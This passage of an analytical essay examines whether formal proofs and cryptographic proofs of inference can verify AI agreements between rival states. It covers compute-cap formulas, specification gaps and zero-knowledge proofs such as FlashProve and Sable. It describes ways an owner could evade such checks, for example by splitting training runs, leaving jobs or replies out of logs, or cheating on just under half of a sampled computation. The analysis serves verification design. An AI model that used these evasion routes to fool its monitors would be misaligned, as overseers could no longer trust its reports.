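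Similar mistakes are common even where nobody intends to deceive. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five widely used collections of formal problems for testing AI provers in Lean. Automatic tools flagged 4,833 possible defects and mechanically confirmed 398 of them. Some theorems were false, and others were vacuous, meaning their assumptions could never all hold at once, so any conclusion would follow. The defects raised some provers' scores and lowered others'.

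A reader can also misunderstand a statement because of how a proof assistant displays it. Wiedijk's *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012) names this problem after the computer scientist Robert Pollack. A system is Pollack-inconsistent if the theorems it prints lead to a contradiction when read back in as displayed. The kernel may be sound, but the text on the screen doesn't mean the same thing as the internal formula. For instance, a developer might define a new symbol that looks like "≤" but means something else. The screen would then show "operations used ≤ cap", but the proof would be about another relation. Wiedijk found this defect in many proof assistants. He proposed that the system read its own output back before showing it, and add detail if the result differs from the original formula.

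In October 2026, OpenAI published manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced by working on roughly 4,000 problems, which gave mathematicians a great many statements to read. Many of the manuscripts included proofs in Lean. Kang and Kim report that the press counted 722 manuscripts at the time of release and that OpenAI's description listed 719 on 9 October, but they do not explain the difference. OpenAI warned that it had not formalised every result and that some of the unformalised ones could have problems.

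One of the formal results rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in a certain region. If the kernel is sound and accepts the proof, the statement in the file is a theorem. Someone still has to read the definitions and confirm that the function and region in the file are the ones number theorists mean. OpenAI's catalogue listed the review status of its formal proofs as "unchecked". Kang and Kim, writing in November, cite no outside review that had settled the matter.

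A machine-checked proof leaves people much less to read. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an AI mathematics release in which a reader can check twelve formal statements and the definitions they use instead of 249 pages. The release was listed as "agent-reviewed", so people had not yet done that reading.

The parties can avoid part of this problem by writing the statement before anyone looks for a proof. In the Lean tasks that Shu and colleagues set, the checking side fixes the theorem in its own files. The agent may submit only a proof of that exact theorem, and the proof may not add assumptions or use Lean features that could bypass the kernel. As in proof-carrying code, this prevents the prover from substituting another statement, though the parties may still agree on a bad one.

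### What proofs cost

The standard example of a laborious proof is the one for seL4, the small core of an operating system. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. The proof has about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code, and took about 20 person-years. They assumed that the compiler, some low-level code and the hardware were correct. They expected a similar project to take about six person-years now that the tools and methods existed.

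At the original rate, verifying a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years. This estimate is crude because large programs have parts that interact and others that nobody needs to verify, but it shows why people have mostly applied such proofs to small, critical components.

Chip makers have more experience than anyone else with proof on an industrial scale, and they combine it with simulation. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola et al., 2009) describes one of the most ambitious cases. Intel relied mainly on proofs for the part of the processor that carries out instructions, and dropped its usual programme of tests. This took some 20 person-years. For whole chips, engineers still run the design on huge numbers of random inputs, because the number of possible states grows too fast for automatic proof. Even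 a proof about a single component can be slow. In 2023, engineers reported that one for a division circuit ran for seven and a half hours. But they only have to run it once per design, and a rival who checked a certificate would not have to repeat the search.

Neural networks are harder still. One of the largest in the yearly competition for neural-network verifiers is VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The verifiers must prove that very small changes to a particular picture will not change its label. A language model with 100 billion weights is about 700 times larger, and the properties that rivals care about are far more complicated than whether a picture keeps its label.

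AI has made proofs much easier to find. Shu and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol solved an average of 16 out of 24 practical tasks in Lean, DRAT (the format that drat-trim reads) and Dafny (a language for verified programs), each within ten minutes. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra solved about 12. These results are limited evidence about proofs in general, because the tasks are small and Shu and colleagues kept only those that Sol could solve when given the reference solution and that at least one weaker model failed. OpenAI's catalogue is a more impressive sign of scale, although it covers mathematics, not software.

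Software verification involves a lot of work besides finding proofs. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an experienced user of formal methods writes that his worst frustrations with Lean have rarely involved proving a single theorem. More often, a theorem turns out to be false because of an earlier choice of definition, and he has to rebuild much of the project. Tweag (2026) describes using a language model to build a small verified program for solving logical formulas. The developer chose this project partly because its fairly clear specification gave it a good chance of success, and specifications for AI agreements are unlikely to be as clear.

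Proofs that are easier to produce would still help in practice. Critics in 1979 complained that programs change too often to justify verifying them. If an AI can repair a proof overnight, an owner could supply a new certificate with each version, and the rival could check it in minutes.

### Safe systems without a proof

Some safe systems will have no proof that they are safe, however easy proofs become to produce. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims to prove a limit of this kind. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because a program that prints them has to contain nearly all of them.

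Hasan considers a record *x* of one AI decision, including the input, the output and the policy. He proves that, for any fixed and reliable proof system, there is a threshold for *n* above which the system cannot prove any statement of the form "*x* complies with the policy and has complexity greater than *n*".

Suppose the system could prove such a statement for *n* equal to a billion. A program could then go through all possible proofs, stop at the first one that proves a statement of this form for this *n*, and print the *x* it mentions. That program would need only a fixed set of instructions and the number one billion, perhaps a few million bits in all. But the system has proved that no program shorter than a billion bits can print *x*, so it has proved something false.

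Hasan's argument does not support the conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. It shows that the system cannot prove that *x* is complex, which the mathematician Gregory Chaitin had already established in 1974, and it does not involve the policy. For example, a rule from Gabbay requires a payment to equal an invoice. If both are the same string of a billion random digits, a checker can confirm that they match by comparing them digit by digit, without measuring their complexity.

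There is a sound argument for a similar conclusion, but it is about programs that must be safe for every input. Kang and Kim base their argument on Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Under mild conditions, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever break a safety rule either. Suppose a reliable proof system could prove the safety of every safe program. We could then test any program by searching for a proof that it is safe and, at the same time, for an input that makes it break the rule. One of the searches would eventually succeed, so we could sort every program into safe or unsafe, which is impossible. Therefore, in any reliable proof system, some safe programs have no proof of safety.

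Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each case instead of relying on a universal verifier. This solves part of the problem, because the checker then only has to confirm that proof. The owner can also choose which system to build, and Turing's result doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular program safe. Kang and Kim therefore advise engineers to design a system so that they can prove it safe before deploying it.

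If a safe program has no proof in the checker's logic, its owner has nothing to attach. The parties could switch to a stronger logic, but both would have to trust it, and other safe programs would still have no proof.

In practice the parties would run out of time long before they reached these limits. Kang and Kim also prove that if a proof search gives up after a budget it can calculate in advance, it will miss infinitely many provable statements, however good the AI that guides it. So a state that says it couldn't find a certificate for its system may be telling the truth, and the system may be safe. An agreement could avoid disputes over such claims by forbidding every system without a certificate, but this would also forbid many safe systems, including most large neural networks unless they ran behind a gatekeeper.

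## Whether the specification and the world model match what the parties care about

Even if the checker is sound and every system under an agreement comes with a proof, two rivals still have to agree on a formal specification of what the proofs must show, and meeting it has to secure what each of them wanted. Doing both is hard because the rules that are easiest to state exactly tend to address the parties' fears only indirectly. For example, a state worried about what its rival's AI can do may end up negotiating over how many multiplications were used to train it.

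### Writing a compute cap as a formula

A cap on training computation is one of the easier rules to formalise, because it concerns a number. In words, it might read "no party may train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations". To write it formally, call each piece of computing work a job. Let ops(*j*) be the number of arithmetic operations in job *j*, and let A(*m*) be the set of jobs that contributed to model *m*. Then, for every model *m*,

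∑ ops(*j*) ≤ 10²⁵, summed over all jobs *j* in A(*m*).

Given a list of jobs, a program could check this almost instantly. The negotiators would spend their time defining ops and A.

The European Commission (2025) has already had to define both. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as having "high-impact capabilities", which gives its provider extra duties, unless the provider can show otherwise. This is a regulatory threshold rather than a cap, but it raises the same questions about what to count. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the rules for these models in place, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

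Suppose that a developer trains a new model with the help of a larger one, and does the following work.

| Job | Operations | Does it count under the Commission's guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Having the larger model write private training examples, of which the developer keeps a tenth | 3 × 10²⁴ | Yes, including the discarded examples |
| Fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) | 0.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
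| Training a separate model to score the new model's answers | 0.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Training the larger model | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |

The total is 9.5 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. It would be 6.8 × 10²⁴ if only the examples that the developer kept counted, and 1.9 × 10²⁵ if everything counted. All three rules are defensible, and each gives a precise formula. Under a cap that used the Commission's definitions, both models would comply, although the new one's abilities depend on nearly twice the permitted computation.

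The parties also have to define what counts as an operation. Many chips work faster at lower precision, when numbers are stored with fewer digits. The European Commission counts all operations equally whatever the precision, but a state that trains mostly at low precision would probably ask for those operations to count for less. Developers also sometimes repeat part of a calculation to save memory, which can raise the number of operations by about a third for a typical language model. The Commission leaves out the repeated operations, so a meter on the chips might show 8 × 10²⁴ operations for a run that the Commission would put at 6 × 10²⁴.

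Linked training runs are harder to count. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as work on the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than about a third of the original computation. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and four other companies in turn each add 2.5 × 10²⁴. None of them reaches a third, but the final model has taken 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations in total. The rule may be a sensible way to divide legal duties among companies, but a rival state would want the total, because it cares what the model can do and not which company did the work.

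A cap on a whole cluster or country must also specify a time period. Under an annual limit of 10²⁵ operations, a state could use its full allowance in the last six months of one year and the next year's in the first six months, putting 2 × 10²⁵ operations into one model within twelve months. The parties could prevent this by applying the limit to every 365-day period. They would also have to decide who is responsible for work on rented chips in a third country, or for a run that an ally starts and the state finishes.

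The European Commission says a precise and exhaustive list of the computation to count is "not feasible", and tells providers to count, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. Officials and courts can apply a principle like that to a new training method, but a proof checker can't, and rivals may not have a court that both accept. They would therefore have to agree on more details in advance than the EU did, and on a procedure for changing them.

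### What the number stands for

The European Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The draft set this threshold at 10²², according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission raised it because the smaller models in its original examples were research projects by universities and non-profits.

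The Commission also allows for exceptions. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech is above the lower threshold but is not general-purpose, because it does only one thing well. A model below the threshold may count as general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. These exceptions bring the rule closer to its purpose, but "a wide range of distinct tasks" is much harder to formalise than a threshold of 10²³ operations. If rivals kept only the number, the rule would be easy to formalise, but it would restrict some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

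A proxy can also become less reliable once people have a reason to optimise for it. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this effect, known as Goodhart's law, as a problem for safety specifications in general. Under a compute cap, every developer would have a strong incentive to get more capability out of each operation. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a model trained at the cap after three years would be as capable as one that needed 8 × 10²⁵ operations at the start. Every certificate would still be correct, but the agreement would no longer limit what the parties had meant it to limit.

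The parties could lower the cap each year, but they would have to agree on how much training methods had improved, and their developers would want to keep that secret.

### Rules against harm

Negotiators might prefer to state their purpose directly and require that an AI system cause no harm. This is easy to agree on in words, but harm has no accepted formal definition. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that such a rule needs definitions of both harm and causation. They cite theoretical proposals for both, some by their co-author Joseph Halpern, and say that neither concept is easy to formalise in general. They call harm a vague predicate, meaning that people sometimes disagree about whether somebody has suffered it.

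A simple definition of harm fails even in some clear cases. Suppose an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Two AI systems independently send a command that cuts off a hospital's power, and either command alone would have been enough. By this definition, neither system harmed anyone, because the patients would have been no better off if only the other system had sent its command.

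Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on almost anything about the person who follows it, so the proof would need a very detailed world model. They also consider forbidding only advice that the system believes to be harmful. That would require less knowledge of the world, but somebody would have to reliably extract beliefs from a neural network.

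A whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, but requiring that a vehicle not hit anything is fairly simple. A proof that the vehicle follows that rule then depends on how well the world model describes the vehicle and the road.

### Models that allow more than can happen

A world model doesn't have to be exact to support a valid proof. It can be a sound over-approximation, which allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. Anything proved for all the behaviours in the model then holds for the real ones. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that puts a temperature below 50 without predicting its exact value. A proof based on that model holds whether the temperature is 20 or 49.

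A vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), and according to its world model, the brakes slow it by between 5 and 8 m/s². If we ignore the time the brakes take to respond, a vehicle with speed *v* and deceleration *a* stops within *v*²/(2*a*), which is 20²/16 = 25 metres at best and 20²/10 = 40 metres at worst. We can therefore prove that the vehicle will not hit a stationary obstacle if it starts braking at least 40 metres away. The proof doesn't require knowing the exact deceleration or how likely each value is.

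On ice, the deceleration might be only 2 m/s², and the vehicle would need 100 metres to stop. If it starts braking 40 metres from the obstacle, it will hit the obstacle at about 15 metres per second. The certificate is still valid, because it covers only roads on which the vehicle decelerates by at least 5 m/s². The model was a sound over-approximation of a dry road, but not of an icy one.

The parties could extend the model to include ice, but the vehicle would then have to drive more slowly everywhere. To be sure of stopping within 40 metres, it could drive no faster than about 12.6 metres per second. If the model allowed for a road with no grip at all, the only safe speed would be zero. The parties can always make a model sound by allowing more behaviours, but if they allow too many, the only system they can prove safe is one that does nothing.

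Hatfield-Dodds thinks this is where the approach fails. In a comment on Ammann's post, he calls it "risible" to claim that over-approximations can be sound and still useful. His objection is too harsh for brakes, since engineers can measure how tyres grip on different surfaces, but it is more convincing for systems that deal with people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person by a set of possible behaviours and proving the system safe for each of them. But if the set includes stepping into the road at any moment, a vehicle would have to crawl past every pedestrian, and if the set leaves that behaviour out, the proof does not cover some real accidents.

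Ammann cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind as evidence that simplified models can be good enough. The robot learned in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and it can beat most people. She acknowledges that this model had no certified bound on its error. A rough model can be good enough to win most games, but a safety proof also has to cover the rare cases.

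Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably would need an accurate picture of the world, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because a planner can choose plans that involve only the parts of the world it understands, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every situation the system might get into.

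Over-approximation works much better for the compute cap. One of the European Commission's formulas multiplies the number of chips by the time in use, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of its examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours, and the Commission puts the total at 6.5 × 10²³ operations by assuming that the chips ran at half their maximum speed. If the parties assumed full speed, they would get about 1.3 × 10²⁴. This is a safe upper limit if the figures for chips, hours and maximum speed are right, and nobody has to measure the speed the chips achieved. The drawback is that an owner whose chips ran at half speed would use up its allowance twice as fast as if its actual operations were counted.

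The parties could treat estimation errors the same way. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. An agreement could require the estimate plus 30% to stay below the cap, which would limit reported totals to about 7.7 × 10²⁴.

### Monitors and short guarantees

The monitoring that Ammann and Dalrymple and colleagues propose is one remedy for a wrong world model. For example, the vehicle might measure how well its tyres grip and slow down if the road is slippery.

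The monitor has to detect the ice early enough. On ice the vehicle needs to start braking 100 metres from the obstacle, but under the dry-road model it would start at 40 metres. At 20 metres per second, it covers the 60 metres between those points in three seconds. A monitor that detects ice only when the vehicle brakes for the obstacle is therefore too late. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues want an autonomous vehicle's monitors to act predictively.

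Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, a design that makes the proof easier. A capable but complicated controller drives the vehicle, and a simple one stands by. The system repeatedly checks that the simple controller could still bring the vehicle to safety over the next few steps, so nobody has to prove that the complicated controller is always safe. If the simple controller would soon be unable to do this, it takes over. The check only has to cover a short period, but it still relies on the world model. If the model wrongly assumes a dry road, the check can pass even when the brakes couldn't stop the vehicle in time.

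Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that a real guarantee would need no monitor is unfair to Ammann, but the reliance on a monitor does matter to the parties. Once the vehicle is on ice, its safety depends on the monitor and the backup, and the original proof doesn't cover either unless the model includes them. An inspecting party would also need to see the monitor's alarms, since an owner could otherwise keep presenting a valid certificate after learning that its assumptions had failed.

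Another remedy is to limit how long a guarantee lasts. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a day and ε equal to 0.001, the probability is at least 97% for 30 days but only 69% for a year.

Renewing a 30-day certificate twelve times does not by itself improve the second figure, because the monthly risks add up to nearly the same total. Short periods help if somebody re-examines the model before each renewal and, for example, changes the assumptions about the brakes for winter. The parties would also need a reason to believe the figure for ε. A failure rate measured in ordinary use would not account for a cheat who chooses to operate its system in the conditions that the model leaves out.

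### What a safe DNA synthesiser must refuse

The dispute over DNA synthesisers shows how much depends on the choice of specification, which is a separate problem from establishing which synthesiser the customer has. Dalrymple and colleagues want the machine to refuse sequences that someone could use to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances.

Dickson thinks that this would require simulating whole human bodies. He notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He adds that a sequence can do harm in more than one way, for example by encoding a new virus or by being inserted directly into a person's cells with gene-editing tools. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree about the difficulty, writing in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to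 tell whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

Ammann replies that a safety proof does not need a precise prediction. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she would compare every protein it encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair could let the virus in. For a virus with 30 proteins and 3,000 kinds of surface protein, there would be 90,000 pairs to check, each involving only a tiny patch of the cell's membrane. If no pair allows entry, she concludes, the virus is not dangerous. She accepts that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

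The logic is sound in part, because viruses multiply only inside cells, but textbook virology gives reason to doubt the pairwise comparison. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, which a comparison of proteins alone would miss. Herpes simplex viruses need several of their own proteins to act together, so testing each one separately could also give the wrong answer. A model of the whole patch of membrane might handle both problems, but it would be larger and harder to verify. Viruses also mutate, so one that cannot enter human cells today may have descendants that can.

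Even a perfect test of viral entry would cover only part of what Dalrymple and colleagues want to prevent. Some snake venoms kill by blocking receptors on the outside of muscle cells. A virus that attacks wheat could cause a famine without infecting a single person. Ammann's test is therefore best understood as a possible specification for one kind of danger, and it has not yet been shown to be an over-approximation even of that danger.

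Ammann would build it into a larger system. AI would flag fragments that might help something enter a cell, and researchers would develop antibodies against the resulting threats. Synthesisers would refuse fragments for which no antibody worked, and a monitoring network would look for the other fragments in the environment. She says this is too hard for current technology.

Omohundro's list of permitted sequences avoids the biological prediction. Rivals could agree on the formal text almost immediately, but they would then have to agree on the biosafety board that drew up the list.

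The list also hinders research. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of 100 letters, so almost every new design would need approval. The rule also covers only what leaves the machine. Ammann wants to consider everything someone could make from a sequence with ordinary laboratory methods, which is closer to what the parties care about but much harder to specify.

### Rules that a machine can decide

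*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, May 2026), a cryptography preprint, is clear about which rules certificates can cover. It proposes "proof-carrying output", in which an AI system returns an answer with a proof that the answer follows a published rule. An authority publishes the rule as a predicate φ, which takes the signed input *x* and the output *y*. The output complies exactly when φ(*x*, *y*) = 1.

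The predicate must be decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes with a yes or no answer. Avni and colleagues allow two kinds of rule. The first is a logical statement about a limited range of things, such as "every job on this list used fewer than 10²⁵ operations". The second is a rule about measurements over a limited time, such as "whenever an obstacle is within 40 metres, the vehicle brakes until it stops". They report working examples for calculating tax, checking an autonomous vehicle and explaining recommendations.

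Before anyone acts on an answer, its user records a commitment to the question, the rule, the answer, the proof and the time in a ledger that nobody can edit. The user reveals the proof only if there is an audit. Between rivals, this would stop a party from inventing a justification later or quietly switching to a more convenient version of the rule.

Avni and colleagues explicitly exclude rules in free prose, the authenticity of inputs and the correctness of the specification. These exclusions are reasonable for a tax office, which can check a payslip with the employer and has a legislature to correct a bad rule. But they cover most of what rivals would dispute. If a state submits a signed list of training jobs with one job missing, φ will add up the rest and return 1. The signature identifies who submitted the list but doesn't show that the list is complete. Rivals also have no common authority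 to publish φ, so they would have to negotiate and sign it together.

### From prose to formulas

Somebody has to turn the agreed prose into a formal text, and AI could do some of this work. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how AI might learn to do this for mathematics. One AI system translates statements from papers into formal language, and another tries to prove them. A translation counts as correct if it can be proved and helps to prove the same further results as the original statement. They wrote in 2024 that the available translators were not yet good enough to start this process.

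AI has since become much better at finding proofs, but that is weak evidence that it can translate treaties accurately. A mistranslated theorem often turns out to be false or useless, so someone may notice the mistake, but a mistranslated treaty clause may look perfectly sensible. Even in mathematics, where the original statements are far more precise than most treaties, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found many faulty formal statements. Before relying on AI translation, rivals would need to know how often it captures what negotiators meant, which scores for proving theorems do not measure.

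Translating the formula back into prose is a useful check, but a reader can still miss an important difference. Suppose an AI system turns "no party may train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations" into a limit on each training run. Translated back into English, the formula becomes "no training run may use more than 10²⁵ operations". A negotiator might not notice that this version lets a developer use more than 10²⁵ operations on one model by splitting the training into several runs.

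A better use of AI is to look for cases in which two versions of a rule disagree, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. Here it might find the example of a model trained in two runs of 6 × 10²⁴ operations each. The limit on each training job permits this model, but the limit on each model's total training forbids it, so the negotiators can see what they have to decide. They do not have to trust the AI's judgment of the example. Ammann likewise wants AI to find surprising consequences of a specification, while people remain able to audit the formal text.

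This method can expose a gap, but it can't show that none remain. Each side would also have an incentive to search in private and keep quiet about any gap it hoped to exploit, so both need to be able to run their own search before they sign.

The table gives a rough ranking of rules that rivals might consider, starting with the easiest to specify.

| Rule | Can the parties specify it? | How a system could comply and still defeat the purpose |
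|---|---|---|
| The synthesiser makes only sequences on an approved list | Yes, as a comparison with the list | The board has approved a dangerous sequence |
| No single declared job uses more than 10²⁵ operations | Yes, once they define an operation | The developer splits the training into several jobs |
| No model receives more than 10²⁵ operations in total | Yes, after long negotiation over which work counts | Better methods produce a more capable model within the cap |
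| A vehicle stops before any obstacle | Yes, for stated ranges of speed and grip | The road is icier than the model allows |
| The synthesiser makes no virus that can enter human cells | Only in part, because the biological model is unproven | The product is a toxin, or a virus that attacks crops |
| A model gives no significant help with biological weapons | Not at present, because "significant help" has no formal definition | Any narrower substitute, such as a list of forbidden answers, misses other kinds of help |
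| An AI system causes no harm | Not at present, because harm has no accepted formal definition | Any substitute for "harm" leaves out something that the parties care about |

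## Whether the running machine is the one the proof describes

Suppose two rivals have agreed on a specification, and one sends the other a sound proof that a certain model meets it. The recipient still has to find out whether that model is the one running in the sender's data centre. Dickson thinks this requires physical inspection, while Ammann hopes that cryptography and secure hardware can do much of the checking.

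The cryptographic methods need the least trust in anyone's hardware, and they became much faster in 2026. But they only show where a single reply came from, while the rivals want to know what a data centre is doing. To learn that, the inspecting party has to rely on devices inside a building the other party owns.

### Proofs that a reply came from certain weights

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways the provider of a hosted language model could save money without the customer noticing, such as using a smaller model, storing the weights with fewer digits, skipping layers or reusing an old answer. A zero-knowledge proof of inference (the use of a trained model to produce output) can expose such substitutions.

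1. The owner publishes a commitment to the weights. In a simple version, it computes a fingerprint of each part of the file, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left. Changing any weight changes that last fingerprint.
2. A user sends a prompt, and the owner runs the model and returns the reply.
3. The owner's prover records the intermediate numbers in the calculation and commits to the record.
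4. The prover shows that the record satisfies the equations that define the model, starting from the prompt and the committed weights and ending with the reply.
5. The user checks the proof against the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply, without seeing the weights.

A checker can confirm the equations without repeating the calculation because a random test exposes almost any error. Running a language model mostly involves multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a prover claims that *AB* = *C*. The checker picks a random column of numbers *r* and tests whether *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*. For matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the test takes about three million multiplications, while computing *AB* the ordinary way takes a billion.

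For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If *r* is (3, 10), then *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* both equal (277, 629). If the prover changes the 50 to 51, *Cr* becomes (277, 639) and the test fails. The test would miss this error only if the second number in *r* were 0, which is very unlikely when it is chosen at random from billions of possible values. Proof systems for language models use related but more elaborate tests, in which the checker never sees the matrices.

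The prover must commit to *C* before it learns *r*, since otherwise it could choose errors that cancel out. In practice the prover derives *r* from a fingerprint of everything it has committed to. A dishonest prover can keep changing its data slightly to get a new *r*, so the chance of success per attempt has to be tiny. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, puts that chance at about 1 in 2¹⁰³ for a system that proves the output of models with around 30 billion weights.

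Solberg also had to deal with a less obvious weakness in Sable's equations, which save time by comparing only remainders after division by a prime number. If the prime were 101, 60 + 60 would leave a remainder of 19, so a prover could write 19 where the model computes 120 and still satisfy the equation. Sable therefore proves limits on the numbers involved, so that none of them can wrap around its actual prime, which is about 2.1 billion.

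### What proofs of inference cost

A 2024 system took close to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it had tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning it uses only some of its weights, about 17 billion, for each token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes).

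Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the prover handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip. A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

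FlashProve still needs 72 to 94 times as much chip time as the model takes to read a prompt. Reading a prompt takes less time per token than writing a reply, so the overhead for a whole conversation would probably be lower. Solberg reports an overhead of 41 to 50 times for Sable, which proves 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for about 6.4 cents.

Suppose a company handles 100 billion tokens a day with a model like Maverick and wants to prove all of them. One H100 can prove 110 tokens a second, or about 9.5 million a day, so the company needs about 10,500 chips just for the proofs. If a chip costs $2 an hour, the proofs cost about $500,000 a day, or $5 per million tokens.

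The company could commit to a log of all its replies, and the inspecting party could ask for proofs of only 300, picked at random. If 1% of the replies in the log came from another model, the sample would include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Proving 300 requests of 1,024 tokens would take one H100 about 47 minutes, so computing time is no longer a strong objection to proofs of inference between rivals. A bigger problem is that the company can leave replies it wants to hide out of the log.

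The two systems also prove different things. By default, FlashProve checks only one token per request, confirming that the model ranked it highest given the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Solberg points out that if a provider cuts a reply short, FlashProve accepts it as complete. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops and any random choices along the way. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and after about 19,000 of them a checker could work out the weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public, not those that rivals want to keep secret. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes might leak something about the weights.

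Trusting either system also means trusting its software. FlashProve comes with two checkers, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean. Anthropic used Lean to prove that the slow checker accepts only statements that the protocol's security theorem covers. The fast checker has no such proof, although the two agreed on every test. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the code all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

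### Whole numbers and rounded ones

Both systems prove the output of a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. Companies normally run models with floating-point numbers, which bring back the rounding problem that Hatfield-Dodds described. According to Solberg, FlashProve's whole-number version of Maverick gives a different most likely next token from the ordinary version at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching throughout, even at the lower rate.

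Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that in FlashProve's own tests, none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. An honest owner who ran the ordinary model would therefore fail the strict check almost every time. For proofs to be useful in an agreement, the owner would have to actually run the whole-number version.

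This reduces speed and accuracy, though perhaps by a tolerable amount. Solberg wrote software that serves Sable's version of a 32-billion-weight model. With 32 requests at a time, it generates text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version. The perplexity of Sable's version, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, is 8.3% higher than the original's. Whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

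Song wants to prove replies computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic instead. The owner commits to a record of the calculation, and the proof covers random blocks of it, allowing for small rounding differences. With the default settings, the method is designed to catch an owner who gets at least half of the computation wrong. Each sampled block has at least a 50% chance of exposing such an owner, so 105 samples all miss with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. An owner who tries 2⁶⁴ times has about a 1 in 2⁴¹ chance of succeeding at least once.

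An owner who cheats on slightly less than half of the computation always passes the check. Song considers this acceptable because the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model, affect nearly the whole computation. Rivals would probably want a stricter threshold. Catching an owner who cheats on 10% takes 691 samples in each of three groups instead of 105, and proving then takes 6.6 times as much computation. The method is also at an early stage. Song, an independent researcher, needed 450 seconds of chip time to prove a response from a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

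Other researchers also save time by sampling. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly chosen layers of a network after the owner has committed to all of them. Its test on a model with 70 billion weights was a single run. If an owner altered one of that model's 80 layers and the checker picked eight, the chance of catching the change would be 10% per reply. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks only the numbers along a sampled path through the network. The owner can commit to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full proof for the same model took 388 seconds. Such checks are good at catching an owner who replaces the whole model, but much less likely to catch one who changes a few numbers.

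### Proofs of training

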